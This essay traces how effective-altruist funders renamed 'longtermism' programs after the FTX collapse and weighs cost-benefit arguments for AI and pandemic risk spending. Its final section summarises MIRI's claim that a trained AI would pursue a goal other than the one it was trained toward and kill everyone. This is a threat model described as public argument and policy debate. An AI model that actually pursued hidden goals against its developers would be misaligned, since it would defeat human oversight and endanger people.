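### The team that grew the movement

The Open Philanthropy team that recruits people to these causes had already changed names. In March 2022 it was the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building team" (Zabel, 2022, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*). It later became "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and by September 2023 it was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* mentions the former name in one line and doesn't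 explain the change. An explanation would be more informative here than anywhere else, because the change removed both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from the name.

The team stayed the same under its new name. When Claire Zabel stepped down as its head, Open Philanthropy noted that she had led it for more than five years, including its time under earlier names. Open Philanthropy also refiled old grants. In July 2022 it recommended $85,000 for projects to grow and develop the effective altruism community. That grant, *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*, now appears under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a category whose connection to community growth may be unclear to new readers.

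The new name is arguably more accurate. Open Philanthropy had said in 2021 that it was looking both inside and outside the movement for people who wanted to protect the distant future. If the team was also funding people outside the movement, "effective altruism community growth" was too narrow. "Capacity building" is vaguer, but it covers a biosecurity researcher who has never been to an effective altruism meeting.

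The funder also kept naming the movement in public. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the page of the fund that now does much of this work, lists "projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement" among the work it funds. In March 2026, a population research center at the University of Washington shared a call for applications that lists effective altruism first among Coefficient Giving's interests (CSDE, 2026). So people looking for a grant still learn that the funder supports effective altruism, while people who glance at its list of programs no longer do. The funder may have wanted to distance itself from the movement in front of outsiders without leaving it. The evidence fits equally well with a funder that chose a broad heading and put the details underneath, as most organizations do.

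### Giving What We Can and Longview

Giving What We Can renamed its page "Safeguarding the long-term future" to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. In a note on the page, the charity explains that it changed the title to match the causes and organizations it now recommends. One of its researchers gave a fuller account in reply to Tom Barnes, an effective altruist who had complained about the shift away from longtermism. The researcher, who gave the old title as "creating a better future", wrote that the change "really was not based on PR".

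The researcher explained that donors might give to the same charity for different reasons. One may want to protect everyone who might ever live, while another may think a disaster in the next few decades is likely enough to worry about. "Reducing global catastrophic risks" was meant to describe what they have in common. The term includes existential risk, so the charity could still recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist. He added that some published arguments had helped persuade him and his colleagues, including one that people don't need longtermism to care about saving the world.

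He is a fairly credible witness. He said he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see others move away from it, so he had no obvious wish to make the shift look good. But he could speak only for the reasons he knew about. His distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because choosing a title that won't put off donors who reject longtermism is close to what many people mean by public relations. The difference is that he also thought the broader title was more accurate.

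Some evidence also supports the official note. An older version, Giving What We Can's *Safeguarding the long-term future*, lists nuclear catastrophes, runaway climate change and engineered pandemics as example threats. The newer version replaces climate change with uncontrollable AI, and the charity explains that it currently has no climate recommendations because it updated its list after evaluating the organizations it relies on for advice. So the recommendations did change, but dropping climate change fits oddly with the new title, since climate change is easier to describe as a global catastrophe than as a threat to human existence.

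The edit to the page was incomplete. Under the new title, a heading is still about why "creating a better future" is important, and the text still refers to safeguarding the long-term future. By 2026, the menu on Giving What We Can's website listed "Existential Risk", with the gloss "Protect future generations", as one of three cause areas. The same menu listed "Global Catastrophic Risks" as a category of charities. If the charity once worried that the stronger term would frighten donors, that worry no longer kept it from using the term.

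Longview had more reason than most to worry about its associations, because it had received a large grant from the FTX Future Fund and had ties to MacAskill. It launched its Longtermism Fund in August 2022, the month his book came out. The fund had been renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed it for Giving What We Can.

The change may also have had a reason unrelated to FTX. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* distinguished the fund from the older Long-Term Future Fund, which often backed researchers early in their careers. The new fund was for donors who were less familiar with longtermism and would prefer to support larger organizations whose work takes less background to understand. Some of these donors might not have known the word "longtermism", which made it an odd name for the fund. Without a statement from Longview, it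 is impossible to say how much this contributed to the change and how much FTX did.

Longview changed the fund's name before its description. For a time, Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* still described the fund as working "to safeguard the long-term future" by reducing existential and catastrophic risks. A later version refers instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies". The fund's causes stayed the same throughout: advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

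Giving What We Can stopped managing the fund's communications in the same month as the evaluation. It explained that it wanted to judge Longview's grants impartially, and the researcher who replied to Barnes specifically denied that the fund's brand was the reason. Giving What We Can then finished the evaluation, recommended the fund, and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which it would not have done if it had wanted to distance itself from Longview.

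### Navigating Transformative AI and Coefficient Giving

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was more willing to explain its name changes. On 15 October its *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI". Because most of its AI grants are for reducing risk, some people had concluded that it opposed AI, or even technology in general, and it wanted to correct them. It also gave two smaller reasons: it is better to say what you are for than what you are against, and the new name is shorter.

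Open Philanthropy said openly that this reason was about reputation, but it wanted to lose a reputation for hostility to technology. The announcement does not mention effective altruism, though people who think effective altruists want to stop AI may find it hard to separate the movement from that hostility.

It said that it was not leaving any area or changing how it chose grants, and that the "vast majority" of the money would still go toward preventing catastrophes. On the same day, its staff told AI safety researchers that their view of the odds had not changed either, and that they still found it frighteningly plausible that humans would lose control of AI and die out. They also gave those researchers a reason for the new name that is less prominent in the main announcement. They thought it fitted their wider mix of grants better, since someone who thinks loss of control outweighs every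 other danger would choose different grants.

The new name also leaves room for grants that help humanity get the most out of AI, a field in which Open Philanthropy said it was still developing its thinking. It said it could have described such work as "mitigating the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", which is very close to the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In this instance, Open Philanthropy chose a plainer name because the older language was hard for readers to follow, rather than because of stigma.

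A month later Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), written by the organization's communications director, explains the change. The director had joined in the summer of 2024 and made reviewing its public image an early priority. For most of its history Open Philanthropy had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It now wanted other donors, but many outsiders thought it and Good Ventures were the same thing. People also confused it with better-known organizations, and the "Open" in its name no longer fit because it no longer published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert. In February 2025 the leadership decided to try a naming agency and to keep the old name if nothing better turned up. The agency suggested "Coefficient", which combines "co" for collaboration and "efficient"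 for cost-effectiveness.

The figures support this account. The lead-poisoning fund that Open Philanthropy had started in 2024 raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners. In an essay on the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 up to November. It was also turning each of its programs into a fund that other donors could join. The organization did therefore change in the way the new name was supposed to signal, though it said its mission stayed the same.

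Neither the essay nor the communications director's account mentions effective altruism or FTX. But Vox's interview with Berger, reposted on QOSHE as *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), describes Open Philanthropy as "inescapably associated" with the effective altruism movement. When Vox asked what problem the old setup had failed to solve, Berger answered, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve", and said that advising many donors had been the plan from the beginning.

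Open Philanthropy could have wanted both to attract more donors and to distance itself from effective altruism's reputation, since a new name might help win over a billionaire who is interested in lead poisoning but wary of the movement. Still, the old name contained none of the disputed words, and an organization trying to escape the association would probably have avoided a new name that a journalist could shorten to "efficient giving".

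Coefficient Giving used to keep a single central database of grants, but each of its funds now displays its own featured grants. The organization presents this as one result of turning its programs into funds. The change may matter more to critics than the new name, because it may make it harder for outsiders to add up who has received what, which is how critics have traced the connections between these groups.

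### Announcements and footnotes

Essays explained both of the 2025 changes, and the second also came with a press release, an interview and a new website. Neither change removed "longtermism" or "effective altruism" from a name. The changes that did remove those terms, in 2023, received much less publicity. Open Philanthropy explained one of its changes in a glossary and did not explain the other. That autumn it told newsletter subscribers about more than 20 jobs in its "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio" without mentioning that the portfolio had a different name in the spring. Giving What We Can put a note on the relevant page. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces the end of the fund and recalls its launch in August 2022, but omits the name it had then.

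The lack of an explanation may mean little, since few people outside an organization care what it calls its internal teams, and the name of the whole organization deserves more attention. But Open Philanthropy had publicly explained the end of "near-termism" in 2021, a change of the same size, and it could have written a similar paragraph about "longtermism" two years later.

The organizations made these changes quietly, but they disclosed the old names. Open Philanthropy put "formerly known as" in its job advertisements and on its team page, and Giving What We Can still tells donors that the Emerging Challenges Fund was "previously called the 'Longtermism Fund'". Organizations trying to hide a name change don't usually do this. They may have wanted to stop using a word without starting an argument about it, or they may have thought the changes too dull to announce.

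### Names that stayed and organizations that closed

Many organizations kept their names. The Centre for Effective Altruism did so after the collapse, although it had been one of the FTX Future Fund's largest grantees. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund also kept theirs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that gives university researchers money and practical help, was still listed under that name in 2026 on the Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had used the milder term "global catastrophic risk" since long before FTX existed.

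These cases don't show that the words were harmless. A research center that changes its name gives up years of citations and has to explain the change to its university, so it may put up with some embarrassment instead. The organizations that kept "existential risk" also deal largely with academics and with donors who already know the term. The clearest changes came from organizations recruiting staff or asking a wider public for money. With so few examples, this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if the harm a word does depends on the audience.

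80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, kept its name but changed its work in March 2025. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, because it thought companies might plausibly build such a system by 2030. It would do less to build the effective altruism community and almost no research on careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours said its values had not changed and described them as "deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism". It had already ranked AI as its top problem since 2016.

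Some names disappeared because the organizations or funds closed. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, which had earlier dropped its longtermist name, and will include donations that arrive by 30 September 2026 in a last round of grants. More than 2,000 people gave to the fund, and it paid out over $3.5 million. Longview says that a public fund takes sustained attention and that it is better at advising major donors. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds has announced that the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept its name, is also closing at about the same time.

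Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Oxford did not reopen it under another name. Its name had included neither "existential risk" nor "longtermism". According to the institute, the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FTX may have made the institute harder to defend in its last year, but the institute's trouble with the faculty began two years before the exchange collapsed.

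## The case for dropping the words

While Bankman-Fried was still a celebrated donor, some effective altruists already wanted to talk less about "longtermism". On 6 April 2022, seven months before FTX failed, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022) that the word rarely helped in practice and might do harm. He cited the FTX Future Fund as one example of how far the word had spread.

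### The argument before FTX failed

Alexander cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He argued that if this is right, badly designed AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and anyone under about 50 should take the risk personally. Yet effective altruists often began by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. Alexander wanted listeners to argue about whether the danger was real, but this approach led them to argue about the philosophy first.

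His reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. If the risk from AI is real and near, it threatens people who are alive now.
2. Concern for those people is reason enough to reduce it.
3. Longtermism is therefore a premise that the argument doesn't need, and it repels possible allies who reject it.

Alexander looked for decisions that longtermism would change. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only living people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would try to prevent the war, for the sake of everyone who would otherwise never be born. Alexander thought such choices almost never come up, and he had to invent a guaranteed cure for poverty to make the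 two options equal.

Claire Zabel, who ran the Open Philanthropy team that recruits people to these causes, reached a similar conclusion in a July 2022 memo, published the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (2023). She asked her colleagues to imagine forgetting how they had come to work on existential risk, and then hearing that a catastrophe might be close. She doubted that they would decide to recruit help by teaching people effective altruism first. Most of them had come to the work through effective altruism themselves, and she thought this made them overrate that approach. She worried that they were losing capable people who found the ideas too utilitarian or too abstract. She also thought the word "longtermism" suggested sustainability and far-off concerns, which was misleading if the technology was imminent.

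Her memo may be the closest thing to an explanation of why her team changed its name in 2023, although she presented it as her own hypothesis and not the organization's position. If the memo does explain the change, the team's reasoning came before the scandal.

Zabel also felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism when she expected them to end up working on something much more specific. A co-founder of the effective altruism group at Microsoft had the same worry in *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, posted on 31 August 2022. The group told colleagues about charities with measured results, and the co-founder feared that some would look up the movement, find it preoccupied with extinction, and feel they had fallen for a "bait and switch". On this view, dropping the words makes the movement more honest, because people learn at the start what they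 are joining.

The Microsoft post also objects to the word "altruism", because people who don't want themselves and their families to die are not being altruistic. By treating the prevention of extinction as a charitable cause, the movement puts off people who would work on it for other reasons, including a high salary, and people who want to help the poor and find longtermism bizarre.

### Counting only people alive today

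The second step of the argument rests on a short sum. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War, and it includes nobody who has yet to be born.

Any given project, though, could remove only part of the risk behind the 80 million figure. A program that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Alexander reckoned that a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. At that price, spending up to about $3.4 billion on the program could be justified without mentioning the future.

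The case for the program is much weaker if the risk is low. Suppose the total risk is one in a million, and the program again removes a hundredth of it. It now saves 80 lives in expectation, and has to cost less than about $340,000 to compete with the health charities. A longtermist who expects ten trillion future people would put the benefit at 100,000 lives. So longtermism matters most to people who think the danger is remote, and without it, advocates have to persuade listeners that the danger is not remote. Alexander would have welcomed that, since he thought they should be discussing how likely the danger is.

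Distant dates are a bigger problem. If the catastrophe comes in 2150, hardly any of its victims are alive today, so the harm is almost zero if we count only living people. Someone who expects dangerous AI in a century has to care about future generations to worry about it. But caring about great-grandchildren is enough, and most people already do that without a philosophical argument.

Even a high, near-term risk may not make AI the best use of a donation. The Microsoft post quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as work on global health or animal welfare when future people are left out. If Lifland is right, concern for people alive today justifies working on AI but not choosing it over bed nets. An effective altruist who wants to move money from malaria to AI still needs longtermism or a more optimistic estimate of how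 cost-effective AI work is.

The Microsoft post also relies on self-interest, which is a weaker motive than concern for everyone alive. A commenter under the post calculated that if the risk is 10%, the whole field can reduce it by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work, then that researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Across the world's population, that saves thousands of lives on average, but it benefits the researcher's own survival less than 20 minutes of exercise would. A selfish person therefore has good reason to vote for precautions against AI, but very little reason to spend a career on them.

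Self-interest can even work against prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of impatience, compares the risk of one's own death with the risk of human extinction. Having children is a partial hedge against one's own death but not against extinction, so someone who expects extinction may sensibly decide to spend now and leave less for prevention.

### The same argument for governments

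Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate cars and pollution. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, applies the same rules to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. It combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying this way in the next decade would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

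They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they calculate its value in five steps:

1. They assume the package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
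3. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, the harshest rate US regulators use, which leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes, even with no value placed on future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these numbers to count against their own conclusion, but the 0.1 points in the first step is a judgment. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. At 0.05 points the package would fail, at least on their cautious figures.

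AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, and nearly all the rest is for preventing pandemics. So the calculation mainly supports spending on vaccines and wastewater monitoring. On the same cautious figures, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000. Nobody knows how to measure whether a research program has achieved that reduction, though it seems small enough to be easy to achieve.

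Discounting also makes the date of the catastrophe matter. If the same benefit came after fifty years instead of ten, the $1.27 trillion would be worth about $43 billion today at a 7% rate and about $290 billion at 3%, both less than the $400 billion paid today.

Shulman and Thornley's main complaint about longtermism is that the best-known argument for it "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care, or build sealed underground colonies to restart civilization, and voters would vote it out. The objection applies less to longtermists who also believe in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens, as many presumably do.

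In any case, they think ordinary cost-benefit rules would achieve almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, because each added precaution is worth less than the last. In their invented example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading this decade and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

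Shulman and Thornley's main exception is for what they call "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild, which would save almost nobody now alive. They want longtermists to argue for these goods openly and governments to spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year. So they would still use longtermism to persuade citizens, but not to set government policy.

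The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes it worth spending $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting future generations. Officials don't need to know any population ethics to follow his comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

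### When present lives favor building AI sooner

Bostrom himself raises the most uncomfortable objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people who already exist and finds that they could gain from taking very large risks. About 170,000 people die every day. If a successful superintelligence would end most of those deaths, delaying it by sixteen months would lead to more deaths than the 80 million expected from a 1% risk of extinction.

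In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligent medicine, their risk of dying each year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that launching the system kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy whenever

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x < 97\%$$

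The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. Under Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often better to wait for safety research, though usually for less than ten years. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read the paper as mostly favoring a rush and called that position abhorrent.

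This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to drop longtermism but still wants AI companies to slow down. Longtermists have a reason to wait, since a delay of decades is trivial compared with losing the whole future. People who count only present lives need a different reason. They might doubt that the promised medicine will arrive, or argue that a company has no right to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Both are respectable answers, but the simple calculation about 80 million deaths is no longer enough to settle the matter.

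### Three kinds of distancing

People who want distance from these words often mean different things. They may want to drop "longtermism" but keep "existential risk", to replace both terms, or to separate from the effective altruism movement.

Alexander wanted to drop "longtermism" when talking to non-philosophers, though he thought philosophers who really were longtermists should say so. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that most high-priority work doesn't need longtermism to motivate it. Zabel takes a milder position. She said people should keep using "longtermism" and "effective altruism" where they fit, but that her colleagues were using them too broadly.

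Dropping only "longtermism" makes it harder to argue for projects that mostly benefit the distant future, such as refuges or slow changes in a civilization's values. It also leaves "existential risk" awkward to use, because the term includes permanent losses of potential that kill nobody, and it is hard to explain why those are so terrible without talking about the long-term future. A speaker who only means that everyone might die would do better to say "extinction".

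Several funders have replaced both terms with "catastrophic risk." Shulman and Thornley supply the best argument for this, because they define a catastrophe by how many people it kills and don't have to ask whether humanity would recover. But the new term can change which dangers get priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A funder who takes "catastrophic" literally should therefore care more about nuclear weapons, and might have less money left for AI. Barnes warned in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) that the change might bring in more resources at the expense of longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes.

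"AI safety" is more concrete and isn't tied to a philosophy, but it leaves out pandemics and nuclear war. Zabel favored some recruiting directly for AI or biosecurity, but still thought a broader label was useful for explaining the ideas the fields share.

The Microsoft post goes furthest, suggesting two ways to separate from effective altruism. One is to give the whole movement a new name and keep "effective altruism" for the part that deals with charity, much as Google became one company within Alphabet. The other is to create a separate movement to prevent extinction, which people could join without reading any moral philosophy. Jonas Vollmer suggested a milder change in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*. He thought the name might put off skilled professionals, and that organizations could talk more about their specific causes. According to a reply to his post, he clarified that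 he meant a change of emphasis, not a new name.

Some separation might also help charities for the poor and for animals. According to Zabel, some people who work on those causes felt that existential risk was damaging their reputations. But leaving the movement could make recruitment harder, because Zabel conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people working on existential risk had come through effective altruism. In 2022 she knew of relatively few who had joined out of concern about existential risk alone, though she thought this was less true a year later. She wanted effective altruism to remain a strong route into the work and was unsure about building a rival community.

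The separation may be happening without a formal decision. In October 2025, William MacAskill reported in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that some people saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade as AI safety grew. He argued against letting that happen.

### What the scandal added

After FTX collapsed, the argument for dropping "longtermism" needed much less evidence. If the word doesn't help with a particular audience, even slight harm is a good reason to avoid it. In early 2022 the word was likely to confuse or irritate listeners, and a year later it might also remind them of stolen customer deposits. A speaker can consider that association unfair and still decide that a talk about AI is the wrong place to dispute it.

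The argument is strongest for someone addressing the general public who thinks the risk is high and close. It is weaker for a researcher who puts the risk at one in a million or a campaigner who wants a decades-long pause, because they may need the premise the word stands for.

A new name does little to hide who funds an organization. Someone who hears a talk on "AI safety" probably won't look up who paid for it, but a journalist or a hostile congressional aide will, and may trace a grant to Coefficient Giving and from there to effective altruism. An organization could refuse the grant, but few other donors could replace the money.

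Shulman and Thornley's paper is a useful test because it changes the argument as well as the vocabulary. The 2024 version lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a member of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, so a critic could call it the same movement in more official language. The critic would still have to say which step of the argument is wrong. The paper takes its value of a life from the Department of Transportation and its discount rate from federal regulators. The weak point is the probabilities, which come mostly from Ord, a founder of effective altruism. But replacing his 10% for AI with 5%, the median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers that the paper also cites, would still leave a risk large enough to be worth reducing.

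No new name can remove the fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice living people to the future. To address this fear, Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit rules and citizens' own generosity would support. They say the commitment should apply to private lobbying too, where outsiders would find it hardest to check.

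## The case for keeping the words

People who defend the old vocabulary think longtermism changes more decisions than Alexander allowed in 2022, when he argued that it almost never changes one. If he was right, little would be lost by replacing the word. The defenders also worry about misleading recruits, and some doubt that softer words persuade anyone.

### Killing 99% and killing everyone

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to think the opposite.

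In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99% of people, or 7.92 billion, leaves 80 million survivors, whom a war that kills everyone would also kill. For someone who counts only people now alive, those extra deaths add about a hundredth of the harm. But if ten trillion people could live in the future, and the survivors of the first war would rebuild, extinction also prevents those ten trillion lives, which is over 1,200 times the number the first war kills.

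Barnes, in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, his 2023 note on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people who talk only about global catastrophic risks mostly miss this difference. It can reverse the ranking of two grants, as in this invented example:

| Program | Lives saved in expectation, counting people now alive | Lives saved, counting ten trillion future people too |
|---|---|---|
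| Lowers by 1 in 1,000 the chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity | 4 million | 4 million, if humanity recovers |
| Lowers by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone | 80,000 | About 100 million |

A donor who counts only living people would value the first program fifty times as much as the second, while a longtermist would value the second twenty-five times as much as the first. In practice, the first donor might pay for hospital capacity, and the longtermist might pay for protection against pathogens designed to kill everyone.

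The example assumes that the survivors would recover, and one commenter under Barnes's note said that a huge amount depends on that assumption. If the survivors of Parfit's first war had only a 10% chance of rebuilding, that war would destroy 90% of the expected future, and extinction would destroy only the remaining 10%. The war and the further step to extinction are about equally bad when the chance of recovery is one half. So a longtermist who is pessimistic about recovery should worry about nearly all global catastrophes, and the broader term suits her well.

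Barnes also pointed out that preventing extinction might secure only 1% of what humanity could achieve. On his longtermist arithmetic, getting from that "okay" future to a great one would then add 99 times as much value as preventing extinction. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill wants people to work on questions such as who governs space and what character AI systems should have. A funder that considers only catastrophes would probably reject a project to write good rules for settling other planets, because those rules may not prevent any disaster on Earth.

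Claire Zabel, who had argued in a memo for using the terms less, gave another example in her reply to Barnes. She could imagine that the well-being of digital minds might come to matter more than keeping AI systems under human control, and that the two goals might conflict. Someone who had joined only to keep humans alive might not see any conflict.

People who favor distancing can accept all of this and still change what they say in public. A funder can use "existential" in its grant criteria and "catastrophic" on its website. Precision also helps only if listeners know the definitions, and many don't. Another commenter suggested talking about "future generations", a phrase environmentalists already use. It would replace "longtermism" and keep most of its meaning, including a reason to treat extinction as worse than a disaster humanity survives.

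### Telling recruits the real reason

Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the shift to "global catastrophic risks". He expected the new language to attract more money and people, which he welcomed on longtermist grounds. But he thought it was wrong to persuade people with one reason while secretly wanting them to act for another. He also found the change disorienting. Effective altruists had promoted longtermism aggressively when MacAskill's book came out, and a year later they had nearly disowned the word while hardly acknowledging it.

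His worry about the community's reasoning is more specific. Suppose work on AI is the best use of a donation only if future people count, and philosophers then find a decisive flaw in longtermism. People who joined because of the longtermist argument would notice and move their money to malaria or farm animals, but people whom the movement had steered straight into AI careers would carry on, because nobody had told them that the choice depended on it.

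Barnes also thought it was inconsistent for effective altruists to keep giving to global health if reducing catastrophic risks is the best way to help people alive today.

A technical AI safety researcher replied that he was not a longtermist, and that Barnes, in talking about public relations, had wrongly assumed that everyone doing the work was. For people like this researcher, the broader term describes a real coalition. Someone from the Effective Institutions Project, a group that advises donors, said that its rough estimates favored preventing catastrophes even over a ten-year horizon, though they left out animal welfare. On this view, bed nets are the best option for donors who insist on strong evidence, and other donors may reasonably choose differently. If the rough estimates are reliable, this removes much of the inconsistency.

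The commenter with the sharpest reply called the older arguments more dishonest than the new name. Alexander had warned that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The commenter thought this was misleading from anyone who takes seriously only disasters that kill everybody, and who might not care about one that left more than 0.01% of humanity alive. Such a disaster could kill more than 7.99 billion people and leave about 800,000 survivors. By this standard, a funder is entitled to a new name if it starts to care about recoverable disasters, but not if its priorities stay the same.

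Giving What We Can is a borderline case, since its researcher said it would still recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist. A donor who wants to help people alive today could end up funding a project that helps almost none of them. The charity could prevent this by labeling those projects, without putting "longtermism" back in the title. Similarly, a hospital founded by nuns can be honest with patients without having "Catholic" in its name, as long as it tells them which treatments it won't provide.

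The argument from honesty therefore supports disclosing an organization's reasons more than using any particular name. It is strongest against an organization that never tells the people who work for it what those reasons are. It also leaves open whether the new words attract more people. One researcher told Barnes that he knew of no study that had tested this directly, though he said that Rethink Priorities, a research group, had done related surveys.

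### Saying that everyone will die

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. It then turned to warning the public. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its communications manager had heard from several people that MIRI should be more diplomatic, and gave three reasons for refusing:

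1. Many other organizations already take the diplomatic approach. Much of their staff agrees with MIRI in private but says something weaker in public.
2. Audiences are tired of political messaging and can tell when someone is manipulating them.
3. MIRI is asking for drastic measures, and politicians will adopt them only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their own children.

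The third and best reason is that a legislator who hears about "societal-scale risks" will reasonably wonder why the response should be a worldwide halt and not a reporting requirement. MIRI accepted that some people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, and hoped that a reputation for straight talk would outweigh this.

MIRI defends the claim, but only partly defends the vocabulary. Its communications strategy uses "x-risk" freely with supporters, but in public MIRI prefers simpler words. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction for newcomers, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Bostrom's "existential risk" also covers lost potential, which the word "extinction" leaves out. Although MIRI prides itself on bluntness, it put this point in a footnote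 to the communications strategy, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic because it would squander a great deal of potential.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the same approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They compare training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. Developers who train a system toward one goal, they argue, will likewise end up with one that pursues another, and a superintelligence would kill everyone while pursuing it. They want a treaty that bans further progress and puts large collections of AI chips under inspection, with military strikes on violators as a last resort. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares told Brazil's Exame that the book's title is a common-sense warning, not a claim of certainty.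 He compared it to saying that everyone on a bus will die if it goes over a cliff, even though a tree might conceivably catch it.

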